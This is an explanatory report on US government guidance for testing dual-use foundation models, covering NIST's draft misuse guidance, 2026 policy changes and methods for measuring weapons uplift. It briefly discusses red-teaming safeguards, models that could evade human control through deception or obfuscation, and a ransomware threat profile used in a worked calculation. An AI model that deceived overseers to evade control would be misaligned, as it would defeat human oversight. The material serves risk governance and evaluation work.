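# Guidance for developers on dual-use foundation models, and metrics of AI ability in science, mathematics, code and reasoning

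## What did the US government ask for in 2024, and what became of it?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data, such as a large part of the text on the public internet. People can then adapt it to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The same model can draft a letter, repair a computer program and explain how a virus enters a cell. Developers find out what a model can do mostly by trying it, because they did not build in each ability separately.

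Governments and companies want to know how good an AI model is in general, for instance at science or mathematics, and how much it would help someone who wanted to build a weapon or break into a power company. In October 2024 the US government asked a small office to assess both. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it "the Center" under all three names.

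### How testers find out what a model can do

The cheapest tool is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A mathematics benchmark might hold 300 problems, each with a known number as its answer. A program gives the model every problem, compares its replies with the answer key and reports the share that match. Benchmarks are appealing mainly because anyone with the same questions and scoring rule can repeat the test on another model.

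A capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do. Benchmarks are one kind. Others include trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, and exercises in which a model attacks a practice computer network. These tests don't establish what a model will do when ordinary people use it, or what harm would follow. For example, a model might be able to write working attack code but refuse nearly every request for it, and its code might add little to what criminals can already buy.

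In red-teaming, a practice that takes its name from military exercises, testers play the adversary. They try to make the system misbehave, building on attempts that nearly work rather than following a fixed list of questions. This produces a set of failures and some idea of how much effort each one took to find. If a red team finds nothing, that is rather weak evidence that the system is safe, since a more patient team might have succeeded.

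All of these tests depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A poor prompt, a missing tool or too little computing time can make a model look weaker than it is, and a determined attacker will not make the same mistakes. Elicitation can also include fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples.

A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users' requests, or limiting who gets access. Safeguards complicate testing because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. So testers often try to learn what the model could do without safeguards, and then separately test how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

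### Which models count as "dual-use"

The phrase "dual-use foundation model" entered US policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. According to the policy database AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order directed the federal government to protect Americans from the risks of AI while promoting innovation and competition. Under the definition in Section 3(k), such a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts without human labels. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and be useful across a wide range of contexts.

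The last condition concerns danger. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such risks:

- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
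- It enables powerful offensive cyber operations, by automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses across a wide range of targets.
- It can evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition, so one that could help make a nerve agent but refuses to do so still counts. A model also qualifies if someone could *easily modify* it to become dangerous, so testing it as released is not enough to determine whether it meets the definition. The size condition is cruder, because a small specialised model trained on biological data could pose some of the first risk and still be too small to qualify.

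### The two tasks in Memorandum 25

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. Section 3.3 deals with risk, and makes the Center (then AISI) the government's main point of contact for developers who volunteer their models for testing before or after release.

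Subsection 3.3(e)(ii) contains the first task. Within 180 days, which ran out on April 22, 2025, the Center had to issue guidance telling developers how to test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models. The guidance had to cover at least five topics:

1. how to measure abilities relevant to the risk that a model could enable the development of biological and chemical weapons, or automate offensive cyber operations;
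2. how to address societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people;
3. how to develop mitigations against malicious or improper use;
4. how to test whether safety and security mitigations work;
5. how to manage risk over the whole life of a model, from before development through to release.

The list does not exactly match the definition in Order 14110. Its first topic omits nuclear and radiological weapons because the White House assigned nuclear risk testing to the Department of Energy, which could use classified information. The list also omits evasion of human control, but a related duty covered something similar. It required the Center to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable models of the day) and check, among other things, whether they could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. The list adds harassment and impersonation,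 which are not in the Order's definition.

The second task, in 3.3(e)(iii), had the same deadline. The Center had to develop or recommend benchmarks "or other methods" for assessing what AI systems can and cannot do in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. It could add categories it judged relevant to "general-purpose capabilities likely to have a bearing on national security and public safety".

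That clause is nearly the memorandum's only explanation for putting mathematics in a section on risk. The rest has to be inferred from its opening pages, where the White House described a shift towards "increasingly general-purpose" systems, developed mostly outside government, and expected the trend to continue. It said agencies might move work from separate purpose-built tools to systems that share one multi-purpose ability. It also said AI would probably affect almost every field with security significance, and a country slow to adopt it would risk losing ground to its competitors.

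On that view, a general measure shows how far ahead American models are and might also give early warning of dangerous abilities, since the reasoning that solves a hard problem in organic chemistry can also help someone make a poison. Measuring the lead requires only a fair comparison between models. But the early warning depends on the empirical assumption that scores in the four domains are correlated with dangerous abilities, and the memorandum gives no evidence for this.

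Neither task obliged private developers to do anything, since testing was voluntary and the guidance was advice. The nearest thing to a binding requirement applied to government agencies. Those that released models trained substantially on biological or chemical data had to incorporate the Center's guidance on those risks into their own practice, where appropriate and feasible. The Center also had to give the President a yearly report on its safety assessments, including whether the available testing methods were good enough. In the Energy Department's first round of nuclear tests, evaluators were to test models both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, with elicitation, meaning fine-tuning or other changes that might improve performance.

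### January 2025 to May 2026: a new administration and a new name

The Center had already published a first draft of its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024, three months before the memorandum, and it published a second in January 2025. Days later, on January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revocation came on day 88 of the 180-day period.

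Memorandum 25 stayed in force, but the Center's guidance was supposed to build on guidelines issued under an order that was no longer in effect. That order had also defined the models the guidance was meant to cover. The Center did not publish a final text by the April 22, 2025 deadline.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Slides from that month by NIST (2025) describe the new office as industry's primary contact in government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. The testing role is close to the one in Memorandum 25. The new name dropped the word "safety", and *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that observers expected a shift from safety to acceleration. But the testing continued, and CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese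 company DeepSeek.

But the priorities shifted. By March 2026 the Center was working to the administration's AI Action Plan, and slides by NIST (2026) list the tasks involved. Some continue the work of 2024: developing the science of measuring AI models, and keeping national-security evaluations up to date. Others are new, such as checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation from NIST's general framework for AI risk. The main remnant of the "societal risks" topic was a proposal to consider turning a NIST programme for evaluating deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark.

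In April 2026 the White House removed the Center's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days. The newsletter Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him, and in early May the Center announced that it was expanding its testing agreements with industry. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department then removed a section describing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

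Because one administration created the institute by directive, the next could easily rearrange it the same way. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have established the institute in law, but it did not pass. A bill of the same name followed in 2026.

### June 2026: one order, one memorandum and a reported halt

Within about a week in June 2026, the administration reassigned much of what Memorandum 25 had given to the Center.

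On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It is mostly about cyber defence, but section 3 sets up a new system for testing AI models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build a *classified* process for benchmarking advanced cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days they had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development meets that threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order expressly bars reading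 the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The new category is narrower and much less transparent than the 2023 definition in Order 14110, which publicly named three kinds of risk. A covered frontier model is one that scores above a secret threshold on secret cyber tests. Biological and chemical weapons are not considered. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, is only consulted.

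Three days later, Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". So both 2024 tasks lapsed as presidential instructions on June 5, 2026, more than a year after their deadline.

NSPM-11 contains no successor to either of them. Its long list of addressees leaves out the Secretary of Commerce, and the text mentions neither NIST nor the Center. Its testing provisions cover AI that the government itself will use. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national-security AI systems, for publication "where appropriate". The White House defined reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability as the qualities for such systems, all of which matter to a buyer. Memorandum 25 also covered what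 a stranger could do with a model that anyone can use, which NSPM-11 does not address.

The scope of "associated guidance" is less clear, because NSPM-11 does not define it. It more likely means the companion framework on agencies' own use of AI that Memorandum 25 refers to. A very broad reading might include the Center's drafts for developers, but the misuse guidance was under way before the memorandum existed, and NIST kept publishing drafts about AI evaluation after June, which it probably would not have done if it thought the White House had withdrawn that line of work.

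Then, on June 9, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the Center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the report on June 30 with a letter to the National Cyber Director and the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he accepted the NSA's role but asked them to let the Center publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers, and that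 the Center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

The pause was either partial or short. NIST's list of the Center's news includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16 and August 14. An entry for joint work with the Center's British counterpart appears between them. Assessing Chinese models is politically easy, so these assessments are not much evidence that the Center is free to publish what it finds in American ones.

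### August 2026: a framework without public criteria

The 60 days under Order 14409 ended on August 1. A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline and talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, August 4, 2026).

Outsiders can say little about it beyond what the order contained. In October the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), pointed out that the order doesn't publicly define a covered frontier model and that there are no explicit public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Its stronger criticism is that the director of the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from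 AI developers, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

There is a decent case for some of the secrecy, because a public cyber benchmark can end up in training data and a detailed account of what a model broke into is useful to attackers. These are better reasons for withholding the test items than for keeping the rules of the scheme from developers, or from a hospital that wants early access to a defensive tool.

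In July, the Congressional Research Service also warned that because the scheme is voluntary, it will have gaps if major developers stay out, if agencies draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. It noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and suggested that Congress might consider how that affects companies' willingness to cooperate.

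### The Center today, and what it has published

The Center got its current name after an executive order of September 29, 2026, told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". *AI by any other name*, by the attorney Jennifer Dickey, explained that the order changed no legal definitions for now. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the Center's mission still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mission also covers evaluating adversaries' systems for back doors and foreign influence, and representing the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The description no longer mentions privacy, discrimination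 or free expression, which Memorandum 25 had put within the scope of safety testing.

The first task has produced drafts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first version of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024 and the second, under the same title, in 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) set March 15, 2025, as the deadline for comments on the second draft. An undated tracker entry, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the agency as still processing those comments. A draft on uplift, the extra help that people get from a model compared with their other resources, did not appear until November 24, 2026, when NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. A March 2026 report by NIST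 researchers on monitoring AI systems after deployment is relevant to the life-cycle topic.

For the second task, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on how to run benchmarks on language models. A companion, AI 800-3, covers how to analyse the results statistically; ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, highlighted its use of statistical models that estimate uncertainty more precisely. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (August 2026) reported a further draft, AI 200-2, which describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests. All three documents cover methods, and none makes an official choice of benchmarks for science, mathematics, code and reasoning, so they meet the 2024 request only through its phrase "or other methods".

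The Center's news list has no entry for NIST finalising, withdrawing or renumbering AI 800-1 or AI 800-2. The uplift draft has a number from a different series, SP 2400, which could mean that NIST is retiring the old numbering. But AI 200-2 came out under the old style as late as August, and nothing links either 800-series draft to a new number. The safest reading is that both are still drafts, and that AI 800-1 has been one for more than two years.

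The table pairs documents with the 2024 tasks by subject. NIST did not necessarily write the later ones with Memorandum 25 in mind.

| Task of 2024 | Document | Date | Status, early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance: managing misuse risk | NIST AI 800-1 | July 2024; second draft January 2025 | Draft; comments closed March 15, 2025; no final version announced | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
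| Guidance: measuring dangerous help | NIST SP 2400-801 | November 24, 2026 | First draft; comments open until February 22, 2027 | NIST |
| Guidance: risk after release | NIST AI 800-4 | March 2026 | Published report | NIST |
| Benchmarks or other methods: running a benchmark | NIST AI 800-2 | Early 2026 | First draft; comments closed March 31, 2026; no final version announced | NIST |
| Benchmarks or other methods: statistics | NIST AI 800-3 | Early 2026 | Published report | NIST |
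| Benchmarks or other methods: building one's own tests | NIST AI 200-2 | August 2026 | First draft; comments closed October 6, 2026 | ANSI |

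## What does the draft guidance on misuse tell developers to do?

The second draft of AI 800-1, from January 2025, is the closest the US government came to finishing the first task of 2024. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (the Center's name at the time) set out seven objectives for developers, covering the period from before a model is built to after its public release. The objectives include 20 suggested practices, each with recommendations and a short list of records that a developer could keep for itself or show to outsiders.

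All of the draft guidance is voluntary. Developers can use other methods, ideally explaining why these work at least as well. The draft covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and it excludes small specialised models.

### Before training: threats and plans

The first objective is to identify how people might misuse the model. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the developer has to forecast its abilities, mainly from "proxy models", models already in use that the new one will probably resemble. If the forecast is uncertain and some of the possible abilities are dangerous, the developer should plan to test more often during training.

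Before training, the developer also writes a set of threat profiles. Each one names an actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and which of those tasks the model could help with. One ability can need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service would use automated discovery of software flaws quite differently. For biological and chemical weapons, the Center suggested starting with three non-state actors: an organised violent group with some money, a single person with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer then estimates how likely the harm in each profile is and how bad it would be.

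For this objective, the Center suggested that developers record the proxy models and how they expect the new model to differ from them, the list of profiles with a defence of its coverage, and a risk assessment for each profile. It also suggested comparing past risk assessments with what the proxy models went on to do, where that information is available. This comparison may be the most valuable record in the draft, because it would show whether a developer's forecasts can be trusted.

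Objective 2 is to turn the profiles into a plan. For each worrying ability, the developer decides what mitigations it would need and writes down why they would be enough. The plan also covers security, research on safeguards that don't exist yet, testing before release, and how the company will decide whether to release the model. It should include concrete steps to take if later tests show that the mitigations are too weak, because a company that first considers a bad result a week before launch will find it hard to think clearly.

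### Marginal risk: a worked case

The Center limited the guidance to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. It reasoned that a dangerous answer from a model does not by itself make anyone less safe. The same answer may be in a library, and an attacker may already have better tools or may lack the materials and equipment that a model can't supply.

The draft's cyber appendix illustrates this with a small calculation. We can fill it in with invented numbers for a ransomware gang, which breaks into companies' networks, scrambles their files and demands payment.

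- **The task.** Before each attack, the gang researches its target's staff and software.
- **The tools it already has.** With search engines and some scripts, this research takes 20 of the 100 hours that an attack requires.
- **What the model adds.** It does all of the research, so an attack now takes 80 hours.

The gang can now carry out five attacks in the 400 hours that four used to take, an increase of 25%. If attacks of this kind cost victims $400 million a year and every gang adopts the model, its marginal risk is $100 million a year. In general, when a model takes over a share *f* of the working time, the number of attacks grows by *f*/(1 − *f*). The number doubles when *f* is one half and is ten times as large when *f* is nine tenths. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases attacks far more than automating the first few.

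The answer depends on the baseline. Suppose the analyst overlooks the gang's scripts and assumes the gang does its research by hand, in 60 hours. An attack without the model would then seem to take 140 hours, and the model would appear to allow 75% more attacks, three times the true figure.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that real effects are unlikely to be this regular. The extra attacks may be less profitable because the easy targets are gone, or cheap attacks may attract new criminals. For rare disasters, it suggested multiplying the harm by how much the model raises the disaster's likelihood. Few chemical or biological attacks have occurred, so estimates for them depend heavily on expert judgement.

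One argument for the marginal approach is that it keeps open models, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, from facing stricter limits than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) cited a Commerce Department report that recommended the approach for this reason.

But comparing a model with existing tools can understate the accumulated risk, because those tools include earlier models and so the baseline rises with every release. If five models in a row each allow 10% more attacks than the one before, each looks fairly harmless, but together they allow 61% more. The Center told developers to update their estimates as the world changes, but it did not tell them to also keep a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

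### Protecting the model from theft

Objective 3, which covers model theft, applies throughout the model's life. Someone who steals the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Most of the safeguards in the later objectives therefore depend on preventing theft.

The developer first works out who might want to steal the model, including its own employees, and how capable they are. It can hire testers to try to break in. It then chooses protections to match, such as letting few staff reach the weights, requiring two people for sensitive actions, and watching for large transfers of data. It should also guard against extraction attacks, in which outsiders reconstruct part of a model. It keeps summaries of the evidence about theft and of its security measures.

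This objective probably contains the draft's firmest instruction. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

The amount of security needed depends on the threat. The Center thought that identity checks and access limits could often keep unsophisticated actors from using a model for biological or chemical misuse, even without the highest level of protection for the weights. Cyber misuse is harder to prevent this way because the people who want the model may also be good at breaking into systems. The objective's title includes "if necessary" because a developer that plans to publish its weights has much less to protect.

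### Measuring the risk

Objective 4 covers testing during training, after training, and after the model is built into a product. The Center advised starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, and if an attacker could put in more effort than they did, they should account for the difference.

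An appendix that is new in the second draft classifies tests in several ways, including by setting, by method of grading and by how much of the work a person does. The most useful classification is by how close the test is to the misuse itself:

1. The closest tests nearly match it, for example an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system.
2. A safe proxy needs the same abilities without the danger, such as making a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one.
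3. A subtask is one difficult step in the chain.
4. Some tasks only need similar skills.
5. The loosest tests are simply easier than the misuse.

If a model fails an easier task, that is good evidence that it can't do the harder one, but if it passes, the tester learns little. Cheap tests can therefore help rule out dangerous abilities in a weak model, but they can't establish that a strong model has them. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that the best models already often matched human experts on easier chemical and biological tasks, which made such tests less useful. Models have improved a great deal since, so developers of leading models should probably expect to pay for the harder tests.

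The other half of the objective is red-teaming the safeguards. The developer should give the red team a clear goal, a reason to succeed, protection from legal trouble, and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team has less time or skill than the attacker, the developer can make its task easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model.

The draft guidance tells developers to record the tests they used for each threat profile and the results, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and to explain how the tests relate to the risk. For each red-team exercise, it tells them to record the goal, the team's expertise, the time and access the team had, and how far it got.

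### The decision to release

Under objective 5, the developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, checks that they work, and estimates the "residual risk". If that risk is too high, the developer should consider more safeguards, more testing, a more limited release or a delay. The Center also suggested a margin of safety, since people will keep finding new ways to use a model and get around its safeguards after release. The margin should be larger where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain.

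The developer records the safeguards and the evidence for them, the level of access that each kind of release gives, and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. A risk is acceptable if it falls within the developer's own risk tolerance, and the Center gave no number for that tolerance. Two developers could therefore follow every step, get the same test results and make opposite decisions.

### After release: monitoring and disclosure

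Objective 6 applies once people start using the model. The developer looks for misuse while protecting users' privacy, for example by having software scan requests and send only the suspicious ones to a person. It plans how to respond to incidents and, for the more dangerous models, may hold drills. It also sets up ways for the public and its own staff to report problems. It promises not to sue or ban researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and pays them for the flaws they find. The developer keeps records that describe its monitoring and response plan and include its disclosure policy, its promise to researchers and the terms of the rewards.

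Disclosure, the seventh objective, may apply at any stage. The main product is a public report on the developer's tests, safeguards and decisions, updated with each major version. The developer also shares more detailed information with other companies where appropriate, passes on reports of verified incidents, and records who receives what. For biological and chemical risks, the Center suggested publishing the general method but thinking carefully before sharing detailed threat scenarios, new routes to harm or facts about particular pathogens.

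### What changed from the first draft

NIST said that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. Besides the appendix on evaluations, the second draft added one on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. These take up much of the new draft, which has nearly 60 pages before the notes, compared with about 20 in the first.

The chemical and biological appendix sorts abilities by how much legitimate use they have. Help with planning experiments has many legitimate uses, so an identity check and some monitoring may be enough. Laboratory assistance is riskier, so a developer might also confirm that the user works for a real institution. Help with turning a chemical or biological agent into a weapon has almost no legitimate use, so the developer should restrict it severely.

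That approach works less well for cyber, because a request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. The cyber appendix therefore suggests giving a powerful model to trusted defenders first, much as the 2026 order on frontier models does. The Center acknowledges that the benefit is limited, because many organisations are slow to install fixes and some old systems can no longer receive them.

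For open models, the Center suggested offering the model through the developer's own servers before publishing the weights, to see how people use it. A developer can't recall weights once they are public, so it should also stay in touch with the websites that host copies and learn from them about misuse. A new supply-chain section gives short advice to eight groups, including cloud companies, app stores, outside evaluators and government agencies.

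NIST did not mention that the new draft was also softer in several places. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had told developers to:

- set a level of unacceptable risk for each threat profile;
- release a model only where they had adequately managed the risk, and otherwise consider changing, delaying or *cancelling* the release;
- rely on red teams of outside experts who were meaningfully independent;
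- send information about their practices to independent people who could publicly expose failings.

The second draft no longer sets risk levels for each profile or lists cancelling a release as an option. It makes independence one of several factors in choosing a red team and drops the instruction about exposing failings. The poor quality of the estimates is a reasonable argument for dropping fixed risk levels, but it seems a weaker one for reducing independent scrutiny.

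### How far the draft covers the memorandum's five topics

| Topic in Memorandum 25 | Covered? | What the second draft offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring abilities relevant to weapons and cyber attacks | Almost fully | Three appendices on designing and interpreting tests | No required set of tests, and no result that should stop a release |
| Societal risks such as harassment and impersonation | Hardly at all | Sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images as examples of misuse; a suggestion to label AI-made videos of real people | No appendix on these harms, and no specific advice on harassment |
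| Mitigations against malicious or improper use | Fully for malicious use | Six groups of measures, from filtering training data to delaying development | Accidental harm |
| Testing whether mitigations work | Partly | Detailed advice on red teams | Few techniques for judging whether a safeguard is good enough in real conditions |
| Managing risk over the model's whole life | Fully | Objectives for every stage | Little on what to do about open weights after release |

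The second row is the clearest failure, because companies and researchers can study harassment and impersonation without secret information or a laboratory. The other gaps mostly reflect the state of the science.

### What the commenters wanted

SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, thought the methods were too immature for the Center to recommend so confidently. It asked the Center to give technical instructions with every practice, and to label a practice "aspirational" where none existed. Its best argument was that legislators copy NIST's guidance, as Colorado had done in its AI act, so a voluntary suggestion that nobody yet knows how to carry out could become a legal requirement.

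The second draft met this only partly. The Center added more warnings, including a footnote conceding that developers may not be able to fully achieve some objectives. But it didn't label the individual practices, and it even dropped the word "aspirational" from its definition of an objective. SIIA's point is a better argument for labels than for saying nothing, because developers have to decide whether to release their models however weak the tests are. SIIA did get most of what it wanted on the supply chain, which it had accused the Center of neglecting.

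*Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), noted a need for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second draft did not include this guidance. The Center also removed "deception and obfuscation" from its opening list of misuses, although the definition of a dual-use model still includes a model's ability to evade human control by these means.

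The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, pointed out that the second draft does not help developers prevent bias, unlawful discrimination or accidents (CDT, 2025). The group accepted this because one document can't cover everything and the limits were now clearly stated, but it was concerned that developers might take the omissions as permission to ignore those risks.

In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended arranging the objectives by the model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Center kept its seven objectives but added a diagram that matches them to stages of the life cycle. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the extra detail on timing in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). The diagram probably meets most of the practical need, although a developer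 still has to collect its tasks for any one stage from several objectives.

The most detailed criticism came from Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They first questioned which models the guidance should cover. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size condition, or about 120 excluding narrow models, and that few if any posed serious risks. They proposed explicitly including some models, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and excluding others, such as those that only make images. They also wanted stricter duties for the most capable models than for the rest. The revised guidance kept the old definition and added only that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, so this criticism largely still applies.

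Schuett and colleagues had more success with their warnings about testing. They had warned that a model might score well on a test of weapons knowledge because it had memorised the answers, or might have real knowledge that users couldn't draw out or apply. In the second draft, the Center told developers to compare test results with what happens in the real world, and to check expert gradings against trials with people where possible.

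The Center only partly adopted their other proposals. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide a release, and preferred limits based on what a model can do. The Center dropped its risk levels and told developers to match mitigations to abilities, but did not ask for firm limits. They also asked for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The second draft includes many parts of a safety case but no instruction to combine them into one argument. The Center did not take their advice on monitoring AI agents, which act with little instruction. They had pointed out that an agent's written output may not reveal the harm it does, and that several agents may together cause harm that isn't visible in any one of them.

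SIIA wanted the guidance to treat open models more leniently, while GovAI wanted it to treat them more strictly. SIIA said that developers of open models have less control over how people use them, and feared that regulators would expect these developers to reduce the risk to zero. Schuett and colleagues saw the same lack of control as a reason for more checks before release. They said developers should not publish the weights of a model more capable than all existing ones. The Center's emphasis on marginal risk is closer to SIIA's position, while its advice to release in stages draws partly on GovAI's. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

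Comments on the second draft have had no public answer, because the Center has not published a later version. They include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). CDT used that round to ask for three things:

- Developers should consult independent experts throughout, including social scientists, who know more than engineers about how criminals behave.
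- The Center should explain what each record is for, since a file for internal use and a report for the public need different forms.
- Monitoring should protect privacy, for instance by showing the developer only anonymous summaries of what users ask.

The first request would restore some of what the Center had weakened between drafts. The third involves a trade-off, because a summary of many users' requests may hide the one user who is planning an attack. The Center suggests automatic scanning, with a person looking only at suspicious cases. This seems better suited to rare and serious threats, though it is more intrusive.

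### What any such guidance needs

The draft and the comments on it suggest a short list of requirements:

1. **A clear scope.** Developers should be able to tell whether the guidance is meant for their model, and the most capable models should carry the heaviest duties.
2. **Threat profiles before training**, each with an actor, a chain of tasks and the tools already available. At least one comparison should use a fixed baseline, so that small increases don't go unnoticed.
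3. **Tests with a stated meaning.** Before running a test, the developer should write down what a pass and a failure would each show about the risk, and afterwards how hard the testers tried.
4. **Consequences agreed in advance.** The plan should name the results that would lead to more safeguards, a delay or no release.
5. **Independent checks** by people who lose nothing if the answer is unwelcome.
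6. **Separate advice for open weights**, with the most careful testing before publication, since the developer can't undo it.
7. **Monitoring suited to how people use the model**, including agents that act on their own, with limits on what the developer may read.
8. **Records with a named reader and a purpose**, including a comparison of old forecasts with later events.
9. **An honest label on each practice**, showing whether it is well established, promising or still an aspiration.

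## How is help towards biological and chemical weapons measured?

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because a realistic test would mean making one, so testers use indirect tests. The cheapest is a set of questions about hazardous or laboratory knowledge. A program can put a few hundred of these to a new model in an afternoon. A red team of experts costs more, and an uplift study, in which some people work with a model and others without it, usually costs the most. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a laboratory trial that took about 22,600 hours of its participants' time. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

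A question set measures a model's knowledge, or at least its ability to pick correct answers from a list, but not whether a user would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage to act on a correct one.

In expert red-teaming, specialists judge whether the model's help goes beyond what they could find in the literature. They can examine a whole plan, including the parts that no one wrote a question about. But experts fill the gaps in a model's advice without noticing, so they may rate it as more useful than a beginner would find it. Without a comparison group, they also can't tell how much the model added. RAND, a research organisation, included one in a 2024 study in which small teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and others with only the internet. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups, although the chatbots were public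 versions that refused some of the teams' requests.

An uplift study comes closest to measuring how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because it tests the difference the model makes to what real people can do. These studies are slow, so better models are usually available by the time the results appear. Participants also have to work on a harmless task, which may not resemble the work of making a weapon.

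### A question set in biology

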